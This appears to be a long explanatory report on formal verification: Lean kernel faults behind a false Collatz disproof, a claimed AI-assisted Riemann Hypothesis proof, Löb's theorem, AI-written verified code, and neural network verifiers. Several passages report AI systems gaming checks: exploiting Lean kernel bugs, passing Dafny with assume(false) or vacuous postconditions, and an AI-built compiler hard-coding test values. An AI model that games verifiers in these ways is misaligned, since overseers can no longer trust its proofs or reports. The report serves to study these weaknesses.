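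The standard defence is to isolate the proof from the checker. Comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, starts from a trusted file containing only the theorem's statement. It builds the untrusted proof in a sealed environment and exports the result as plain data that cannot run code. It then confirms that the exported theorem matches the trusted one and passes the data to a kernel. This protects the checker from tampering but not from its own faults. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the notice that accompanied the July fix, acknowledges that the Collatz fault worked even with Comparator.

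Running several kernels addresses that weakness. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different people have written versions of the kernel in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This protects well against accidents, because if a mistake in an honest proof slips past one kernel, an unrelated kernel is very unlikely to miss it too. The protection is weaker if a person or training process is searching for a proof that passes. The search needs only one usable fault in each kernel, and it can combine different faults, as the Collatz disproof did. More kernels still make the search harder, and each fix forces it to start again.

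The kernels also have to be designed independently. Lean4Lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, shared the July fault because he had copied the official kernel's treatment of these definitions.

### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. By August 2026 Claude had proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6 per cent, with a Lean proof that passed Comparator. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis.

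On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it by a different route. He published a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and no comments. A week earlier, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any "Lean-verified" proof: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean?

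The statement was already part of Mathlib, the community library of mathematics for Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how mathematicians added it, along with a definition of the zeta function and proofs of some of its classical properties. Those properties are evidence that the definition is right, since a faulty definition would probably lack them. Volunteers also reread the definitions after Alpöge's announcement.

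*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes another form of evidence, which came from combining the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality. This inequality limits the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Its statement takes much less mathematics to understand than the zeta function does, so a mistaken definition is less likely to go unnoticed.

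Andrew Sutherland of MIT and a group of volunteers worked through the other questions within two days. The archive compiled without errors, and a second build, run offline, produced an identical export. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's. The main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Lean's own checker accepted every module, and four other kernels accepted the export: nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

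Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities stated "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the statement and the proof as correct. According to Maier, some checks were still running the next morning. Lean's default kernel had not finished checking the exported data, and the official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had not completed its kernel stages. Parts of the code bypass the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. Those checks would have caught the faulty definition in the Collatz case, so agreement between several kernels matters more without them.

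Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That leaves out the possibility that the formal statement doesn't express the Riemann Hypothesis, but the statement is short and several people have read it. Five kernels would have to accept a false proof, and two of them have correctness proofs. The evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis is therefore very strong. The same archive also contains a proof of the generalised hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, not for the wider families to which mathematicians often apply the name.

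The Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided by early December whether to award the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from before AI. The rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and gain general acceptance, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Acceptance may take a while, because nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand. His complaint is about what mathematicians owe one another and doesn't affect whether the theorem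 is true.

### A bet on an undetected false proof

After the Collatz case, a formal-methods researcher and a Lean specialist who reviews code for the Mathlib Initiative bet $256 on whether a more convincing false proof would appear within a year. For the researcher to win, someone must publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also examine and discuss the proof, and take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a fault in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

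The researcher argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that companies now train models on Lean because it checks proofs automatically. The Lean specialist also expects models to find more faults, but thinks experts would notice them quickly. An exploit that gets past the kernel tends to cause problems elsewhere. For example, Lean immediately rejects the faulty Collatz definition when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Anyone with doubts can also load the exported data into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it with new tools that the proof's creator could not have anticipated.

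The specialist seems to have the better argument for a short file, which has few places to hide an exploit. But the specialist admits worrying more about one hidden in a very large amount of code, and the Riemann archive shows that experts will have to judge proofs of millions of lines. The bet is also a limited test of the danger, because the researcher can win only if somebody eventually finds the flaw. A false proof that nobody ever detects would count as a win for the specialist.

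### What a system can prove about itself

Two results in logic limit how far a proof assistant could settle these worries by proving that it never accepts a false theorem. They apply to any theory T whose axioms a program can list and which can prove everything that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, can prove. Such a theory can express facts about its own proofs because one can encode each proof as a number. Here □A stands for the arithmetical sentence "T has a proof of A", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

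Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem in 1931:

If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The formula □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. It expresses the soundness of T for the single sentence A. Even if T is sound, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove this formula only when it can also prove A.

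Löb's proof needs three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can reproduce the steps of checking the proof. T also proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), since it can join two proofs together. Finally, T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside T. Suppose now that T proves □A → A. Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences gives a sentence L such that T proves

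L ↔ (□L → A)

In words, L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". The argument then goes as follows:

1. T proves L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. T therefore proves □L → □(□L → A), by the first two facts.
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □A), by applying the second fact again.
4. T proves □L → □□L, by the third fact, and so T proves □L → □A.
5. T proves □A → A by assumption, and so T proves □L → A.
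6. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves L.
7. T therefore proves □L, by the first fact, and with step 5 it proves A.

Gödel's theorem follows by taking A to be ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem and so be inconsistent.

A consistent proof assistant therefore cannot use its own logic to prove that everything provable in that logic is true. But neither theorem stops its kernel from checking each step of a particular proof that a model submits. A proof of the assistant's own soundness would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is sound.

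Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 how Löb's theorem could affect an AI system that designs its own successor. Suppose the system will hand over control only if it can prove that the successor's conclusions are true. If both use the same logic, the system would need to prove □A → A (if A is provable, then A is true) for conclusions it has not reached yet, and Löb's theorem blocks this. A weaker logic for the successor avoids the problem, but each later generation would have to be weaker still. The problem also disappears if the successor submits its proofs one at a time, since the older system can check each one without trusting the successor in general.

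### Checkers with proofs of their own

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Ordinary set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Carneiro showed in earlier work that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Someone who doubts Lean may also doubt the stronger system, so such a proof still rests on assumptions. But logicians have studied these assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. The Collatz disproof relied instead on faults in program code, which a correctness proof for the code can remove.

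Jared Davis built Milawa, an early example, for his 2009 doctoral thesis. It starts with a simple checker and replaces it in stages with faster ones. Before each replacement, Milawa proves that anything the new checker accepts also has a proof under the original rules. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the proof relates the two checkers without establishing that the original rules are sound. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4, a proof assistant with a stronger logic, to prove those rules sound, and extended the proof to the machine code that runs Milawa.

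Candle does the same for the logic of HOL Light, a widely used older proof assistant. In 2022, Candle's developers, including Myreen and Kumar, proved that every theorem its machine code accepts is true under the standard meaning of the logic. The proof assumes that a collection of sets rich enough to give the logic that meaning exists, and this cannot be proved within the logic itself. It also assumes that the processor works as specified.

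Lean's logic is more complicated, and work on verifying its checkers is more recent. Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib, taking 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and the work has exposed one soundness bug. The complicated self-referring definitions behind the Collatz disproof are among the parts that still lack a proof, which is why Lean4Lean could share the official kernel's fault. The checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. If Lean's logic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that such a proof must either assume something beyond that logic or apply to a checker that accepts only part of it.

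A verified checker can still check a proof against the wrong statement, or run on faulty hardware. But to trust it, people have to examine a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code, so they can be much more thorough.

### Is a safe and trusted system less capable than a person?

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan use related ideas to prove a broader result, that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time. Their definitions of these terms are stricter than the everyday ones. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It has general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability, so it fails this definition if a person can solve even one problem that it cannot.

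The argument is easiest to see for questions about whether a program ever stops. Let S be the AI system, and let P be a program that runs S on the question "Does P ever stop?" P stops if S answers "no" and runs forever otherwise, so either answer would be false. A safe system must therefore give neither answer, and P runs forever. A person who trusts S can work out in a few lines that P never stops, but if S gave that answer, P would stop.

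The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on the definition of general intelligence. P contains a copy of S and does the opposite of what S predicts, so S cannot answer correctly, whatever abilities it acquires. A second system with no copy inside P can answer correctly using the same short argument. People fail comparable tests too, since nobody can truthfully say "no" when asked whether their next word will be "no". By this standard, a person who never says anything false would not be generally intelligent either.

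Panigrahy and Sharan also prove versions of the result for planning and for finding paths through networks, and they acknowledge that real systems may use more practical notions of safety and trust. Their theorem does not limit how many ordinary theorems, plans or programs a system can prove correct. A system that answers only when a sound kernel accepts its proof meets their definition of safety for formal claims, and it would give no answer when asked about P.

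## Can AI systems prove that the programs they write are correct?

A programming language gives every instruction an exact meaning, so a checker can examine a language model's program without translating it into logic. Only the requirement needs translation. Verified software was rare before 2025, mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. Models can now write many of those proofs, so getting the requirement right matters more.

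### Proving a short function correct

The usual specification of a function has two parts. A precondition P states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition Q states what must then be true of the output. A function C meets the specification if

for every input x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))

The following function returns the largest element of a list of whole numbers. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

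```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |a|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states the precondition that the list is not empty, where |a| is the list's length. The two `ensures` lines state the postcondition that the result m is at least as large as every element and is in the list. The program first takes the first element as the result, then replaces the result whenever it finds a larger element.

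The loop is the difficult part, because the verifier does not know how many times it will run. The programmer therefore supplies loop invariants, statements that are true before the loop starts and after every pass. The main one here is that m is at least as large as each of the first n elements. Dafny has to establish three things about the invariants:

1. They hold at the start. One element has been examined, and m is that element.
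2. Each pass preserves them. If m is at least as large as the first n elements, then after the comparison it is at least as large as the first n + 1.
3. They imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point n equals the length of the list, so m is at least as large as every element.

Dafny uses the solver Z3 to search for a counterexample to each of these. It also proves that the loop ends by showing that the number of elements left to examine falls by one on each pass. If the programmer leaves out the main invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though it still works. Models that write Dafny therefore have to find suitable invariants as well as code.

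### Specifications that let wrong programs through

The specification needs both lines to determine the right answer. If the programmer forgets `ensures m in a`, the result only has to be at least as large as every element. A program that adds up the absolute values of the elements then passes, although it returns 15 for the list [5, 3, 7]. If the programmer forgets the other line instead, a program that always returns the first element passes.

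A faulty precondition can do more damage. If no input satisfies P, the formula P(x) → Q(x, C(x)) is true for every x, whatever the program does. Such a precondition can look reasonable. A programmer who wants a list in increasing order might require each element to be smaller than the next, but accidentally treat the first element as coming after the last. No non-empty list meets that requirement, so a program that always returns 0 is provably correct for all non-empty lists.

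In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification whose precondition ruled out all the inputs the program was supposed to handle, to see whether the usual tests would catch the fault. The specification earned a perfect score because its postcondition accepted every correct output in the test and rejected every incorrect one. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models make this mistake.

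A program can also pass verification with no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, using a published method that relies on Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic properties of them, such as that they always stop. On a demanding set of tests, 77.4 per cent of all the programs passed. Claude was probably copying the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the model can write specifications. But it does show that an acceptance rate means little when the programs have no postconditions.

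### Rice's theorem and proofs that travel with programs

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem that seems to make program verification hopeless. He showed that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses Turing's result about the halting problem. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program returns the largest element of every non-empty list. To find out whether some program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P, ignores its result and then runs `Largest`. The new program has the property exactly when P stops. The procedure could therefore be used to decide, for every P, whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

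Rice's theorem rules out an automatic checker that gives the right verdict on all programs. It still allows proofs that particular programs are correct, such as the proof of `Largest` using invariants. A verifier can remain sound by rejecting every program that comes without a proof it can check, but this makes it incomplete, because it also rejects some correct programs. An AI system that writes its own code can often avoid such rejections by choosing a program that is easy to prove correct.

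George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. The receiver of a program publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's computer uses the program and the policy to work out which formula must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. If somebody alters the program on the way, the receiver rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered program obeys the policy.

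The producer can therefore be an unreliable language model, as long as the receiver chooses the policy. Many current systems also let the model write the specification, which removes this protection.

### When people supply the specification

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can write a program and its proof to fit a given specification, a task it calls vericoding. The tasks use Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). Nine general-purpose models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

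| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | VERINA tasks solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% | 87.3% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% | 46.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% | 25.4% |

The widely quoted figures are in the middle column, and no single model achieved them. Scores are also hard to compare across languages. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier benchmarks set different tasks in each language, and their benchmark, *AlgoVeri*, sets 77 algorithms with identical requirements in all three. The last column of the table comes close to such a comparison, because it covers versions of the same problems from VERINA, a collection of 189 coding tasks written for Lean. The gap between languages is about as large there. Dafny and Verus use a solver to fill in most of the proof, whereas a Lean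 user has to construct more of it. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' Lean training was mostly mathematics.

They had to block several ways of passing without a proof. For example, a model could write `assume(false)`, which lets Dafny prove anything afterwards, or replace the postcondition with `true`. Among the successful solutions they inspected by hand, roughly 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications badly translated from another language.

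Proof-writing improved quickly after these tests. In the published version of *VERINA*, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks, but its proofs succeeded for only 4.9 per cent. In December 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reported that Aristotle, a specialised prover from Harmonic, had settled 183 of the 189 statements that VERINA's reference programs meet their specifications. It proved 160 and found counterexamples to the other 23.

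In one of the 23, a program has to return the k most frequent numbers in a list. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives the counterexample [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the program does not return them in the order the specification requires for ties. Harmonic considers the specification wrong. About one in eight of the reference programs did not meet its specification, even though people had curated these tasks by hand.

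Logical Intelligence, which makes the competing prover Aleph, reports in *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) that Aleph had scored 100 per cent on VERINA by May 2026. If Harmonic's counterexamples are right, this score must either include disproofs as successes or be based on corrected statements. Logical Intelligence also reports that Aleph scored 94 per cent on VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real software projects, compared with 69 per cent for Aristotle and 65 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

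Systems software is harder to verify because its proofs rely on thousands of facts specific to one project. Verifying about 10,000 lines of C in the operating-system core seL4 took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to suggest the next step of such a proof. The proof assistant Isabelle tries each suggestion, and other programs repair rejected steps and look for counterexamples that show an approach cannot work. If the search stalls, an automatic prover tries to finish the proof.

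This system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems in the test. An earlier project that trained language models on seL4 had proved fewer than 10 per cent. The search and the symbolic tools seem to matter a great deal, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed at a three-step proof that swapping two access permissions leaves no invalid references in memory. Both models misused a common proof command and cited facts that do not exist. But the seL4 developers had already written every theorem in the test, including the intermediate ones, and choosing intermediate theorems is a large part of verifying a new system.

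### When the model writes the specification too

Progress on specifications is harder to measure because no proof can establish whether a specification matches what the user wanted. VERINA tests whether a generated specification accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. By this measure, o3 succeeded on 52.3 per cent of the tasks. Passing depends on which outputs the tests include, so *VeriScale* (2026) used deliberately faulty programs, among other methods, to expand VERINA's tests more than 83-fold. The expansion cost $58.89 in model fees.

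CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks, uses a stricter test: the model must write a specification that is provably equivalent to a hidden one. This gives a clear verdict only if the hidden specification is correct. Nair and colleagues found a faulty one for the area of a triangle. Because of a misplaced condition, it constrains the result only when the base is 0, so it would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. A model that specified the correct formula would fail the test.

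Software for testing specifications has faults of its own. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol make 756 attempts, across four set-ups, to write specifications for VERINA's tasks. The test program recorded 185 passes and 469 failures, and could not score the rest. At least 357 of the failures involved errors in the test program. One specification, for removing duplicates from a list, expressed the requirement correctly but scored zero because the test program could not evaluate it.

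The newest results test all the stages together. Vempaty and colleagues gave their own system, VCG, 687 problems from the VeriContest benchmark and ten attempts at each. VCG uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write a specification, a program and a proof in Dafny, then converts the program to Rust. The outcomes were:

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 6,870 | 100% |
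| Every part of the program verified | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| Verified program also passed hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| Specification also passed the benchmark's checks | 535 | 7.8% |

About 15 per cent of the verified programs failed the hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation for many of these failures, although errors in the conversion to Rust or in the tests could also have caused some. Only 35 per cent of the verified programs passed every check. GPT-5.5 had the best previously published score on these problems, 5.5 per cent, but the two evaluations allowed different amounts of trial and repair.

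These problems are harder than VERINA's, so specification writing may have improved despite these figures. But the figures do show that a model's proof of its own program is weak evidence that the program is correct when the same model also wrote the specification.

### The lean-zip case

The best-known test of AI-written verified software involves zlib, a data compression library used in many programs. In February 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving, rewrite zlib in Lean. According to Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it until it passed, and then proved theorems about it. The project involved about 660 Claude sessions and 653 accepted changes between 19 February and 22 April, according to the talk *My Lean 4 Experience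 and the Future of Software* (2026).

The main theorem concerns any data d of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte, and any compression level:

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

The size limit came from the way Claude built the proof. A later version of the theorem, in slides from Lean (2026), lets the caller choose the limit. The theorem covers every input up to that size, which no amount of testing could do. The theorem is still an incomplete specification. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so other theorems and the zlib tests have to show that the program compresses data in the right format. It also does not cover files that other programs produced, including malicious ones.

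In April Kiran Gopinathan, who later analysed the false Collatz disproof, tested the library with such files and described the work in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early, and told Claude to look for faults. Claude used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, making 105,823,818 attempts, and wrote 48 more files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib.

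Claude found two faults. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashes the program. An attacker could use this for a denial of service, making the program unavailable to other users. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

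The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. It calculates this sum with 64 binary digits, so when n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the result wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond. The Java program that accepts false factors of 8,051 has the same kind of arithmetic error, but here it could let an attacker corrupt memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and Lean's developers soon had a proposed fix.

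Claude found no memory errors in the proved code, partly because the Lean language prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs. Even so, the result compares well with the original C library, for which 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* lists five vulnerabilities, including a high-severity memory overflow. Gopinathan cites a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They found faults in a part the proof did not cover and none in the verified parts that optimise code.

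The title of Gopinathan's article caused some argument because neither fault contradicts the Lean proof, which assumes that the runtime works correctly and does not cover archives. But anyone who installs lean-zip also runs the unverified parts, and a crash does the same harm whichever part causes it. A supplier who calls a program "verified" should therefore list which parts have proofs, what the theorems state and what they assume.

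### Will verified software become ordinary?

De Moura thinks the main obstacle to verified software was the effort of writing proofs. He expects AI to rebuild the most widely used software with proofs included, starting with cryptography, core libraries, databases and compilers. Each verified component would make the next one easier, because anyone using it could rely on the theorem without rereading the code. Bursuc and colleagues imagine future compilers that verify programs as a built-in last step, with people writing only specifications.

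The need for proof is also growing. De Moura mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000, and says it hard-codes some values to pass its tests. He argues that a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests, but "a proof cannot be gamed". That is true when someone other than the model sets the specification and the proof checker is sound, but it was not true of the programs without postconditions that Dafny accepted.

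De Moura agrees that specification will become the central work of software engineering, and he disagrees with the sceptics mainly about how hard that work is. He argues that a specification is usually easier to write than efficient code, and that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as one. For `Largest`, the slow program could sort the list and return the last element. AI would then write a faster version and prove that the two always give the same result. seL4 gives some support to this view, since its simplest specification is about 3,000 lines long, less than a third the length of its C code.

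Nair and colleagues are more cautious. A model that writes a wrong proof gets an error message and can try again, but it gets no comparable signal when a specification misses the user's intention, and better provers do not supply one. Using a slow reference program as the specification does not solve the problem either, because if its author misunderstood the task, a fast version proved equivalent to it will contain the same mistake. Gopinathan draws a similar lesson from lean-zip, where the theorem about archives was missing because nobody had thought to ask for it.

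Some useful properties can be specified with little knowledge of what the user wants. The company Runtime Verification reported in August 2026 that it had rewritten a small part of the Linux kernel in Rust and used Lean to prove that the new code never performs an operation whose effect the language leaves undefined. Such operations cause many security faults in C programs. This property does not guarantee that a program finishes or returns the right answer, but a company could require it of all its software without writing a new specification for each program.

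AI will probably make verified software common first where requirements are short and stable, as they are for compression, cryptography and file formats. Most commercial software has requirements that are long, change often and are partly unwritten, and [requirements about physical harm] are harder still to formalise. These programs are hard to specify as well as hard to prove correct. De Moura notes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device involves choices about values, and a formal version makes those choices public but doesn't determine which are right.

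## What has been proved about neural networks themselves?

A neural network is also a program whose weights fix exactly what it computes, so a verifier can try to prove how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tested. The function `Largest` was easy to verify because its author knew what the loop was for and could write down an invariant. Nobody can say what most of the weights in a trained network are for, so a verifier has to work from the arithmetic alone.

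Most research in this area concerns one kind of claim. Given a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set S of safe outputs, the verifier tries to prove that

for every input x in X, f(x) is in S

or to find a counterexample, an input in X that leads to an unsafe output. For a robustness property, X might contain every image whose pixels all stay within a small distance of those in a given photograph, and S the outputs that give the photograph's label.

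### Bounding the output of a small network

The following network has one input, two units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the verifier has to prove that y is never more than 1. A person can see that this is true because y is just x without its sign, but a verifier has to calculate limits.

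The simplest method bounds each unit's output with an interval. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other. This is impossible because both units have the same input, but the intervals don't record that.

A better method keeps that record by using straight lines. As z goes from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(z) stays inside a triangle whose upper edge is the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

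y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the claim is proved. In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper edge of the triangle is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower edges are 0 and z. If z cannot change sign, no triangle is needed, because ReLU(z) is then z or 0.

Both methods are forms of bound propagation, in which a verifier calculates limits for one layer and uses them to calculate limits for the next. They are sound because the limits always contain the true value, but incomplete because the limits may be too wide. For example, ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − ½) rises to ½ at x = ½ and then falls, but a verifier using the triangles can only prove that it is at most ¾. In a network with many layers, such gaps accumulate.

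### Splitting into cases

Verifiers close the gaps by considering cases separately. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. With this split, even plain intervals prove the original claim. The same split gives the exact limit of ½ for the expression that triangles could not bound exactly.

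The general method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds and stops if they prove the property. If they do not, it chooses a unit whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into one case for each sign, and calculates tighter bounds for both. It repeats this in every case that remains unproved. It also tests individual inputs along the way, since one unsafe output refutes the property. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the network is linear and a standard method can settle the case exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs, so the method is practical only if the bounds eliminate nearly all of them early.

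The most successful verifier of recent years, α,β-CROWN, improves both parts. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the graph of ReLU(z), and the program adjusts the α for each unit to get the tightest final bound. A second set of adjustable numbers, the β, lets it use what each split establishes about a unit's sign without solving a separate optimisation problem for every case. These calculations run well on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

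### Why some networks are hard to verify

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that no choice of bounds is likely to make exact verification fast for every network. They translate 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to make each letter true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", is true.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A small piece of network computes the value of the clause:

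1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

If at least one of the three parts is true, their sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0, and the result is 1. If none is true, the result is 0. The network computes this for each of n clauses and adds the results. The total is n if every clause is true and smaller otherwise. A verifier trying to prove that the total is always less than n will therefore find a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

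The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1, since a value such as ½ could make several clauses partly true. The two-unit network from earlier can enforce this. Given x − ½, it outputs the distance between x and ½. If x may range from 0 to 1 and this distance has to be at least ½, x can only be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues use a similar pair of units, but the condition they print also allows values in the middle. The theorem still holds, since Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021.

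3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every 3-SAT puzzle would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding a counterexample to a network property is also NP-complete, and anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. Proving that none exists may take much longer, as with Cook's problems that have no solution.

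The theorem is about the worst case, and many individual networks can be verified in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with known answers and up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The first realistic networks that anyone verified in detail came from ACAS Xu, a system under development to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Its designers had a table that gave the best manoeuvre for each situation, but its size, more than 2 gigabytes, was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 networks to replace it, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any simulation leaves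 infinitely many of a network's possible inputs untested.

Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

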